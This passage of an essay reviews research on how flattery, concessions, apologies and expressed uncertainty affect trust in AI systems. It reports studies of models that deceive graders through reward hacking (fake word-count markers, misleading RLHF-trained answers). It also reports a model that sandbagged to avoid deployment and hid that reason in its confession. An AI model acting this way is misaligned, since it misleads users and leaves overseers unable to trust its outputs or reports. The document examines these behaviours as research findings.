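People who had changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the experiments, because someone swayed by charm would probably not know it, or would prefer not to say so.

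### How both results could be right

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Costello and colleagues' rapport score covered validation and attention to feelings, which are closer to acknowledgement than to flattery, and acknowledgement did not help the models in Jones and colleagues' conversations either. So the studies roughly agree that showing understanding adds little. Only Jones and colleagues examined praise of the listener, which was not among the 16 strategies that Costello and colleagues rated.

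Jones and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in their evidence about praise. They did not randomly assign participants to be flattered. The models chose when to flatter, and may have flattered people who were easier to persuade. Suppose half of the participants sound tentative and half sound firm, and that models persuade 85% of the tentative ones and 55% of the firm ones, with or without flattery. If a model flatters half of the tentative people but only a fifth of the firm ones, it will persuade 76% of those it flatters and 67% of the rest. The odds ratio would be about 1.6 even though flattery had no effect.

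The researchers tried to rule this out by controlling for how confident people had been in their original answer. When they examined opening messages, they also controlled for the length of the person's own first message and whether it disagreed, probed, or stated a position. The link with flattery remained, which rules out a crude version of my example, though people can sound tentative in ways that these categories don't cover.

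Costello and colleagues assigned their instructions at random, which makes their evidence about warmth stronger. But telling the system to inform people both reduced its rapport and raised the share of its claims that stated specific facts, from about 48% to 53%. If the loss of rapport made the system slightly less persuasive and the added specificity made it slightly more persuasive, the two effects could have cancelled out.

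Their experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Each comparison with the standard version could reliably detect only a difference of about six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. The data are consistent with the facts-only version being 3.7 points worse than the standard one. Among people who began by thinking their theory more likely true than false, 16.5% thought it more likely false after the standard conversation. If removing flattery cut the odds of this by the ratio that Jones and colleagues found, the figure would be about 11%. In a group of 120 people, about 14 would change sides instead of 20, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

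The tasks may matter too. Nobody paid Jones and colleagues' participants for correct answers, and few people care much whether sourdough is half full on day five. Chaiken's likeable administrator had most influence on students who did not expect to discuss his topic, and a compliment might work best under similar conditions. Believers in a conspiracy theory had often thought about it a great deal, and had reasons that a compliment does not address. If the councillor prefers the repair because she once read that bridges are expensive, flattery might change her mind. If she has added up the costs herself, the AI system will probably have to address her figures.

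An experiment could settle much of this by giving all participants the same arguments and adding praise for a random half. It would also need to record whether the praised participants asked fewer questions, because both studies measured changes of mind but not whether warmth or praise made people check less.

### Facts, length and manner in politics

Larger experiments on political opinions also suggest that information matters more than manner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 issues. They gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

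Two of the gentler methods, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than the basic instruction. In deep canvassing, a persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal experiences. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values. Both have had some success when people use them on each other. One possible explanation is that a model has less room for evidence when it spends its replies asking about someone's experiences. Another is that a sympathetic question may mean less when it comes from a machine. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

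Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the conversations. Across the eight methods, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims didn't have to be true, and the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Dark Arts*, a reference page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, calls techniques that work equally well for true and false beliefs "symmetric weapons". Flattery is one, since anyone can praise a councillor's judgement whether or not the bridge will last. A long list of claims that nobody checks can also work nearly as well for a false belief as for a true one.

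Ibrahim and colleagues found that making models warm also made them less accurate. This might not make the models less persuasive, because listeners often can't tell which claims are wrong.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 debaters for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters.

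The researchers then limited an AI system to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about as long as a debater would need to write them. Its advantage disappeared, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This fits the idea that information explains the advantage, since some of the AI system's charm might be expected to survive in short messages. But the result doesn't rule out a contribution from manner, because a 51-word reply has less room for kindness as well as for facts. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to be brief cut rapport more than evidence.

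After practising with the AI system, the coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. They were also 1.0 point more persuasive, but that difference could have been chance. This result is still consistent with information being important, because at 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 extra claims should add only about half a point, which the experiment was too small to detect.

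### When a conversation feels persuasive

Flattery may change how persuasive a conversation feels more than how persuasive it is. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to maintain one of those positions or gave it no position, and never told it to persuade. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their views without talking to the model.

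On an 11-point scale, the model moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that one. When it had no assigned view, it moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another model classified conversations as sycophantic if they reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge. Disagreement too soft to effectively oppose the person's view could also count. Between 87% and 98% of conversations in each group were classified as sycophantic. Sycophancy predicted that people would feel the model they talked to agreed with them, enjoy the conversation and find it persuasive, but it did not predict how far their opinions moved.

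The finding about opinions is less secure than it looks. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so there was little to compare the others with. The study's main analysis also scored opinions on a single scale from "not far enough" to "too far". If the analysis of sycophancy did the same, and sycophancy helped the model argue both sides, it would have pushed scores in opposite directions and the effects would have partly cancelled out. As with flattery in Jones and colleagues' study, the sycophancy was not randomly assigned.

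The model's behaviour when it had a harder case to make may be more informative. When it argued that feminism has gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other groups, and changed the subject in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. It engaged with the person's own reasons in 52%, compared with 85% when it argued the opposite. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that this view conflicted with tendencies the model had acquired in training, although there may simply be fewer good arguments for it. People's views changed less when the model argued this side, but they rated it as about equally persuasive whichever side it took.

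Jones and colleagues' models behaved somewhat similarly: they used "I get why you'd think that" more often when defending false answers. In both studies, a softer manner went with a position that was harder to defend. If this pattern holds more widely, a councillor has a reason to ask for the figures when an AI system keeps agreeing with her concerns but never answers them.

### One man's transcript

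Most of these conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. Someone who confides in a chatbot every day might respond to flattery differently, but there is much less evidence about that. Adele Lopez's *How AI Manipulates* (2025) examines one man's ChatGPT transcript from July 2025, very probably with GPT-4o. Lopez thinks the system manipulated him in ways that went beyond sycophancy, and uses the transcript to follow changes in his mental state. Lopez does not claim to know whether he was ever psychotic or manic.

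Lopez had found no other transcript that seemed to start at the beginning and showed the manipulation and how it progressed. People seldom share such conversations, particularly if they were vulnerable at the time. The case is useful as an example of what can happen and as a source of ideas to test. It can't show how often this happens, because Lopez picked it for being unusually clear. It also can't show that the flattery changed the user's beliefs, because nobody knows what he would have believed after talking to a blunter system.

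### A good record and a wrong answer

Jones and colleagues did study trust over repeated conversations, though only five in one sitting. In their third experiment, 420 students got advice on four questions from an AI system that was either always right or always wrong. About half discussed each question with the system, and the rest got only a one-line hint stating its answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The system then contradicted the correct answer each student had been most confident about, so following its advice meant giving up that answer. The table shows how many students did so.

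| Advice | System right four times before | System wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students in conversations who received feedback on the right answers followed the helpful system 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Those who received no feedback followed the helpful system 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, a difference that was not significant. They did not noticeably adjust to a system that had misled them four times in a row.

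The 67% is what Sobel's theory of the false friend would predict, yet the students were being reasonable. Across the researchers' experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a student knew this and, after the system had given four correct answers, estimated that it was right 90% of the time. If they then disagreed on a question with two possible answers, she should think there was about an 88% chance that the system was right. Her reasoning would be sound, but it would lead her to the wrong answer because the researchers had deliberately picked a question she had got right.

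Whether it was helpful or not, the system agreed with each student's original answer on two of the four earlier questions and disagreed on the other two. The experiment therefore shows how much trust a record of accuracy can build, but not whether a system that agreed with everything would have been trusted as much.

The study also gives little sign that conversation built a special kind of trust. If students had bonded with the system as they talked, its record should have mattered more in conversations than when it gave only hints, but on the main measure, the benefit of a good record was not significantly larger in conversations. Conversation made the system more persuasive whether its record was good or bad, perhaps because the system could give reasons.

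In another of the experiments, only AI systems gained from a good record. With feedback, GPT-5 persuaded people in 90% of final conversations if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers, 51% and 45%, were not significantly different. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often couldn't explain even correct answers well, so being right improved their reputation less.

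People may also keep following a system they have seen fail. When the last question was one people were unsure about, 61% of those who had just seen the system get four answers wrong still took its advice. In a survey afterwards, the same group rated the system's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

A habit of thinking hard seems to offer some protection. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade in the three experiments that measured this, but people who claimed more expertise in the subject were not. Thinking hard can't replace feedback, though, when someone doesn't know enough to check the answer. The councillor won't find out for decades whether the new bridge lasts sixty years, so she may not learn that an AI system got the figure wrong unless the system admits it.

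## What happens to trust when an AI system admits a mistake?

Suppose the councillor asks an AI system how long the new bridge will last, and it answers sixty years. The system could admit a weakness in four ways. It could say from the start that it isn't sure of the figure. It could answer confidently, then tell her before she objects that it had looked up the wrong type of bridge and should have said forty. It could apologise after she finds the mistake herself. Or it could admit that it had rounded the costs but still insist on sixty years, which would be a decoy concession.

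Most of the experiments are about expressed uncertainty and apologies. A limited search found no experiment on how people respond when an AI system corrects itself unprompted, and none that measured belief in an AI system's main claim after randomizing whether the system conceded a minor point.

### Machines that err and admit nothing

Older research looked at how people react when a machine makes mistakes without commenting on them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Three studies used forecasts of MBA students' performance, based on their applications, and the other two used forecasts of how US states ranked for airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw the right answer after each one.

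The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In the first study, participants who had watched it rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Even participants who had seen the model beat the human were generally less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it forecast, though in one study the difference was not significant.

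Losing some confidence in a model is reasonable after learning that it misses by 23 percentile points on average, but people were wrong to switch to a human forecaster who missed by 27. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

An experiment with a robot seems to show the opposite. In *To Err is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), 45 people answered a small humanoid robot's questions and followed its instructions to build Lego models. With 21 of them, the robot made eight planned errors, such as repeating a sentence six times or telling them to throw three blocks on the floor. These people liked the robot more than the others did (4.30 against 3.93 on a five-point scale) and rated its intelligence about the same as the others did.

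Mirnig and colleagues had expected this because of the pratfall effect, in which a blunder makes a capable person seem more human. But people did not find the faulty robot more humanlike, and if anything rated it as slightly less humanlike. Perhaps they just found it funnier, since many of them laughed.

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to act on what a system says. Liking is different from both. Nobody in the robot experiment had to bet money on the robot's judgement, and listeners lost nothing when it repeated a sentence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw errors in the forecasts they were about to pay for. People can also think less of a system without relying on it less. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment with a robot that guided people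 out of a dangerous building, in which people thought worse of the robot after its first error but were no less willing to follow it the next time.

Algorithm aversion poorly describes how people treat language models. Jones and colleagues found that people relied on them heavily from the first question. When people had received no feedback on earlier questions and were unsure of their answer to the last one, the models changed people's minds 89% of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw the right answer after every forecast. Such feedback also made people rely less on the language models.

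Knowing that AI systems make errors doesn't lower everyone's trust in them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey of 192 people about false statements that language models present as fact. Of these people, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group had not known about the problem and probably lost trust while filling in the survey.

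### Does "I'm not sure" help people rely on the right answers?

A system that says when it is unsure could help people decide which answers to check. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it. The study left out the answer itself so that people could judge only by how confident the system sounded.

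This confidence is a poor guide if it doesn't match the system's accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. It also cites a study in which models that explained their reasoning reported an average confidence of 94%, whether the explanation was good or bad. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), models answering in English have even been less accurate when they used words that express certainty.

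Adding more humble phrases would not fix this. Suppose two systems each get 30 of 100 answers wrong, and each says "I'm not sure" about 40 of the 100. The first flags 24 of its wrong answers this way, while the second flags answers at random and so catches only 12. A councillor who checks every flagged answer and accepts the rest will be left with 6 wrong answers from the first system and 18 from the second. Both systems express doubt equally often, and she can't tell which one she is using until someone shows her the right answers.

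Expressing some uncertainty may also increase trust by itself. *Humans overrely* cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that people trusted a system more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. If that holds widely, a system could gain trust by sounding moderately unsure of everything.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) comes closest to measuring how guarded people are, because its logs recorded whether participants followed the system's links or searched the internet. Marking individual tokens (words or parts of words) as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, while marking the relations stated in an answer as uncertain made them check outside sources less. Checking less is sensible if the marks correctly show which parts of an answer are reliable, but if the marks are wrong, people have lowered their guard because the system looked open about its limits, as the council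 might after the consultant's remark about the bridge's looks.

People can also accept wrong answers more often than right ones when the wrong answers are plausible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who got an answer with no sources or explanation accepted it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% of the time when it was right. They also spent less time on the wrong answers. This reversal is not typical, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. But the councillor's question about the bridge may be one of those, since sixty years sounds about right to someone who doesn't know.

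A drop in trust doesn't guarantee more caution. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed scholars which of a model's claims had evidence behind them. The interface moderately lowered their trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a real change.

### Apologies and corrections

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to compare three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a mistake: a rote one, an empathic one and one that explained the error. People broadly preferred the explanation, though they disagreed about what was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. Every chatbot in the study apologised, and only after the user had pointed out the mistake, so the result shows which apology people like best but not whether any of them restores trust.

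Experiments comparing robots' apologies with other responses to mistakes have had mixed results. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes studies in which a robot that apologised and accepted blame kept more trust than one that denied the error. Denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which blaming outside factors repaired trust better than other explanations did. If both findings are right, the most effective response may be to admit the error but blame something else for it, which a system could easily do even when the excuse is false.

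Apologies also restore less trust as errors pile up, according to *WSM-Aware HRI*. The paper reports that a broken promise to do better lowers trust in a robot more than simpler attempts at repair do. In an online survey that Mirnig and colleagues describe, people liked a service robot more and thought it more competent if it apologised for its mistake. They were more satisfied with the service when it offered compensation such as a refund, but hesitated to use it again.

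An apology is useful evidence about the future only if the speaker then behaves differently. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined this with pairs of AI agents that could cooperate or defect over several rounds, and could apologise and pay compensation after a bad round. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often went together with renewed cooperation. Across all the models, though, neither compensation nor cooperative language was reliably accompanied by renewed cooperation, and some apologies came just before both sides defected again. The agents need not have been lying. A model can produce an appropriate apology because apologies usually follow mistakes in its training text, even if nothing links the apology to its next move.

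An apology after a challenge may not show that there was a mistake, because AI assistants sometimes admit to errors they haven't made. Suppose 30% of a system's answers are wrong, and when the councillor asks "Are you sure?" it apologises for 90% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. An apology should then raise her estimate that the answer was wrong only from 30% to 39%. Suppose the system also corrects itself unprompted after 20% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. An unprompted correction should raise her estimate to about 90%.

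An unprompted correction is therefore much better evidence about the answer, though the system makes one less often. It also gives the councillor a new figure to work with. Its effect on her trust in the system is harder to predict. If the experiments on people who confess first are a guide, she would think better of a system that corrected itself than of one she caught in a mistake. But she would not think better of it than of a system whose mistake she never noticed, which is the comparison a company would care about.

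### The missing experiment

There is least evidence on the effects of conceding a minor flaw while defending the main claim, although a model could easily do this in every reply. Findings from Costello and colleagues suggest when such a concession might help. Very few of the people whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell said that the AI's trustworthiness or expertise had persuaded them. Those who hadn't changed their minds complained about thin evidence, but some also said that the AI seemed untrustworthy or biased. Distrust may therefore reduce persuasion more than trust increases it, and a fair-minded admission could remove some of that distrust. However, the complaints may also have been excuses, since people who dislike a conclusion often find fault with whoever delivers it.

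Researchers could test this the same way as praise, by showing a random half of participants an admission of a trivial flaw. Some participants would have to see a main claim that is false.

### How training could produce a decoy without a plan

A language model could learn from human ratings to make decoy concessions, without anyone intending it, if raters reward what they can see and can't check the rest.

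*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found early evidence that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They tried two rewards for this task, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and a more general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program and was rewarded if the program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

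People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for judging correctly. The training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the answers more often. The last two columns of the table cover only cases the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
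|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

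Few people could properly read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in the three minutes the evaluators had, so the figures may overstate how often careful readers would make mistakes. The figures better reflect hurried readers, who provide many of the ratings that companies collect.

Wen and colleagues did not study humble wording, so applying their results to concessions is an inference. Suppose raters give a confident reply about the bridge 6 points and add a point for any visible admission because it seems honest. They take off 2 points if the admission leaves the question unsettled, because the reply seems less useful. Admitting that the costs are rounded then earns a score of 7, but admitting that nobody has checked the sixty-year figure earns 5, which is lower than the score for admitting nothing. Training would favour the trivial admission, even though neither the raters nor the developer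 wanted a decoy.

It is not known whether real raters behave like this. The evidence that models tend to sound decisive suggests that training has not rewarded humility very strongly so far. But a developer who responded by rewarding humble language, without checking whether the doubts were the right ones, would create these incentives.

### Rewarding a confession separately

A developer could avoid the problem by never giving an answer credit for an admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a further instruction prompts it to write a report listing what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it achieved each thing, and anything the model was unsure about. A second model scores the report only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward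 for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a chef's letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to fool the grader. Its confession then acknowledged that it had not met the requirement. The grader was a weak model that counted badly, and the answers got better at deceiving it as training went on. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the failures.

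*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may cheat on a problem yet confess honestly, because an honest confession is easier to produce than an honest solution. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, it can expect more reward from cheating. In the confession, a denial might still fool the grader half the time. But the model can also point to the trick, and a grader can check one admitted fault much more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden ones. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than denial.

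On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, which it describes as the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. That wording suggests 4.4% is a share of all answers rather than of bad ones. If so, and if the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it hid or missed 22% of its misbehaviour, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

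Almost all the misses came when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. This is reassuring about deception but helps the councillor less, because a model that accepts the brochure's figure as correct has no mistake to report, though it could still list the figure as uncertain.

### Can a model still confess only part of it?

People often admit to some of their cheating and keep quiet about the rest, and Barak and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to confess its misbehaviour. One of their tests told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. Confession training made the model more open about most kinds of misbehaviour, but appeared to make it less open on this test. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that the model had mostly admitted to submitting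 wrong answers but had not said that it did so to stay under the limit, and they considered these borderline cases. The reason matters more than the wrong answers to someone deciding whether to trust the model, because wrong answers could be honest mistakes.

The incentives don't rule out a model admitting small faults while hiding a subtle one. Barak and colleagues' argument for honesty works best when a fault is easy to demonstrate, like a false word count. Suppose the grader has a 1% chance of noticing a subtler fault if the model says nothing, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding a confession and marking it down. A model that listed a few small faults and left out the subtle one would then score better on average. To reverse that, the developer would have to penalize a hidden fault more than ten times as heavily as a misunderstood confession. Barak and colleagues also point out that a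 model might answer honestly about everything the developers ask, but leave out problems they didn't know to ask about.

OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring models, and neither of its accounts reports how users respond to them. Showing confessions to users would make it harder to keep the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the answer. Someone who reads a frank confession may give the whole reply a thumbs-up, and if OpenAI then trains the model's answers on those ratings, admitting a harmless fault will increase the answer's reward.

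## How can an audience tell an honest concession from a decoy, and what protects it?

The consultant told the truth about the bridge's looks. If he did anything wrong, it was to pick that fault so that nobody would ask about the sixty years. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their accounts differ on whether a true but carefully chosen admission is manipulative.

### Can a true admission be manipulative?

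The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The consultant doesn't pressure anyone, so only the first two matter here.

Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case of bypassing reason if it worked the way people imagine, but a decoy concession depends on the councillor's reasoning. She hears the consultant admit a fault, wonders why he did, and concludes that he is honest. Her conclusion is wrong because she doesn't know why he chose that fault. If manipulation must bypass reason altogether, he has not manipulated her. The encyclopedia's entry calls this standard too strict because it would also exclude guilt trips and nagging.

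Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The council hears the consultant's words but can't see his reason for choosing them, so a decoy seems to qualify. It may not qualify for a councillor with enough experience of the tactic to recognise it. Alan Strudler suggests that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Stealing thunder can fit this definition, since it stopped helping the defence in one mock trial when the opposing lawyer pointed it out. The department store's flattery doesn't fit, because it influenced people who had seen through it. Nagging is a serious objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because it isn't hidden, yet most people would call it manipulative.

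The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises his view, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator himself thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. On this view, if the consultant thinks the council ought to ask where the sixty years came from, and mentions the ugliness so that it won't, he is manipulating the council. If he thinks the brochure is good enough and mentions the ugliness to be fair, he isn't, even if he uses the same words and the council makes the same mistake. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer intends. *Interpersonal Manipulation* credits Noggle's account with avoiding counterexamples that damaged its rivals, but rejects it.

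AI systems are a hard case for Noggle's account of manipulation. A model that learned decoy concessions from human ratings may have no view about what the user ought to believe, so it may not count as a manipulator even if it misleads people exactly as the consultant does. Another proposal defines manipulation as careless influence, which could cover such a model. It could also cover a speaker who never meant to mislead anyone but didn't care whether he was giving people good reasons.

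The consultant might reply that every speaker has to choose which faults to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. He uses this as cover to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the consultant had to leave something out, but he didn't have to leave out the brochure.

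Noggle's account seems to fit the consultant's case best, because it explains how he could be manipulating the council while an engineer who says the same thing is not. But it makes the difference depend on their intentions, which the council can't see.

### Why speakers should concede

In "But" vs. "Yes, But", Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two ways people respond when their claim turns out to be false. They can say "but" and go straight to the next argument, or say "yes, but", which admits the mistake first. One reader took part of his point to be that a voluntary admission signals good faith and makes the other person want to keep talking. The reader objected to a suggestion that forum moderators should ban people who refuse to admit clear errors, arguing that a forced admission would signal nothing.

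Another reader described holding a belief for a hundred reasons, expecting ten of them to be wrong, and keeping the belief as long as fifty were true. The reader asked how to argue this way and still come across as acting in good faith. Tracy Wilkinson pointed out that some arguments are chains, which fail if one link breaks, while others are thickets of separate evidence, which can survive an error. Suppose we think Alice is Bob's mother partly because both have red hair. If it turns out that Alice dyes hers, a hospital photograph of her with baby Bob is still good evidence. The consultant's argument is a chain, because the new bridge is cheaper only if all his figures are about right.

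It also matters who chose the error. Anatoly Vorobey described checking a blogger's list of 86 news items. He looked up two or three that seemed suspicious and found them false or seriously distorted, but the blogger's supporters replied that three errors out of 86 was pretty good. They had a point, since he had gone looking for weak items. Vorobey suggested having a trusted third party pick items at random instead. If only 5 items in a list of 50 were wrong, the chance that five random picks would land on exactly those five is about one in two million, so five failures would discredit the list. A decoy biases the sample the other way, because the speaker picks the error and has every reason to pick one that makes the rest look sound.

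You can concede a point without abandoning your conclusion. Patheos' *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope* recommends granting that a piece of evidence favours the other side, then explaining why it isn't enough to change your mind. This makes each concession less humiliating, so people can consider evidence more calmly. *Schopenhauer comments on people's vanity, irrationality, stubbornness, and tendency toward rationalization* argues instead that stubbornly defending a position, then reflecting on it after the dispute, may be a better path to the truth than conceding at once. The two views are compatible if the duty is to admit a mistake once you recognise it, which may be after the conversation ends.

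Even sincere concessions can become a technique. A programmer who replied to Alexander called "yes, but" extremely important for his career, because everyone likes hearing that they are partly right. He may well have meant it each time, but his colleagues couldn't have known that from the phrase.

Distrusting every admission would leave the council with worse advice. Suppose there are 100 consultants, half of them honest, and that, as before, 60% of the honest ones and 30% of the strategic ones admit the ugliness. If the council rejected everyone who made the admission, it would turn away 30 honest consultants and 15 strategic ones. Together, those 45 are right 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the consultants it would still listen to. Honest consultants would also learn to keep quiet about faults, including serious ones.

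### Four questions to ask of a speech

The council can instead examine what the concession does to the argument. Suppose the consultant gives this version of his speech:

> "It's a pleasure to speak to people who ask such good questions. I'll be straight with you. The new bridge will be uglier than the old one, and it could run half a million over budget. But a repair costs two million and lasts ten years, and a new bridge costs nine million and lasts sixty. Replacing it is clearly cheaper."

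**Would the main claim change if the conceded point were worse?** However ugly the new bridge is, it would still cost 150,000 a year, against 200,000 for the repair. Its looks matter to the decision only if the town would pay more than 50,000 a year to avoid them. The overrun is a more substantial concession. An extra half a million raises the yearly cost to about 158,000, and an extra three million would wipe out the saving. One of Alexander's readers describes a similar question from street epistemology, a method of helping people examine their beliefs. The questioner asks for someone's main reason for a belief and whether they would give up the belief if that reason proved false. If they wouldn't, it is better to discuss something else.

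**Is the strongest known objection among those admitted?** The strongest objection is that nobody has checked the new bridge's sixty-year lifespan, and the consultant doesn't mention it. The councillors don't know about the brochure, but they can work out how wrong each figure would have to be to make the repair cheaper. Assuming the other three figures are right, the repair is cheaper if the new bridge lasts less than 45 years or costs more than 12 million, or if the repair costs less than 1.5 million or lasts more than about 13 years. The councillors can ask where each figure came from, and ask an independent engineer for the best case against replacement. If she starts with the lifespan and the consultant never raised it, he either didn't know about the problem or kept quiet about it, and the council shouldn't rely on his figure in either case.

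**Does the speaker's confidence fall after the concession?** Conceding the ugliness needn't lower his confidence, because it has no bearing on cost. But the overrun removes a sixth of the yearly saving, and he still says "clearly cheaper". A small drop can be reasonable if he has other good evidence and explains it. Anyone can add "I could be wrong", so the council learns more by asking him what overrun or lifespan would change his recommendation.

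**Does the argument still hold without the praise and warmth?** Without the compliment and "I'll be straight with you", the speech consists of two divisions and a comparison. Their results don't change, so the warmth gave the council no reason to believe the conclusion. If a councillor now finds the speech less convincing, the warmth was probably influencing her. She may not notice this, so she could give just the figures to a colleague who missed the meeting and see what questions he asks.

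An engineer could open with the same compliment and admission, then continue: "The sixty-year estimate comes from records of thirty similar bridges. Four of them lasted less than forty-five years, and if yours does too, you'd have been better off with the repair. I still think replacement is the better bet." She has conceded something that could defeat her claim, said how likely it is, and lowered her confidence to match. She could have invented the records, but the council can ask to see them.

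These questions test the argument, not the speaker's motives, so a sincere consultant who never checked his figures would rightly fail them too. The questions come from reasoning about the bridge example, and it would take experiments to show whether people who ask them judge speakers better.

### Warning people before they listen

Psychologists have tested a simpler protection, which is to warn people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn combined the research in two meta-analyses, one of studies that measured opinions between the warning and the message, and one of studies that measured them after the message.

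People who had been warned tended to resist the message once they received it. In the earlier review by Benoit, the average correlation between warning and resistance was 0.18. If half of all listeners agree with the speaker overall, that corresponds to 59% agreeing without a warning and 41% with one. This effect is more than twice as large as the average advantage of answering an objection over not mentioning it.

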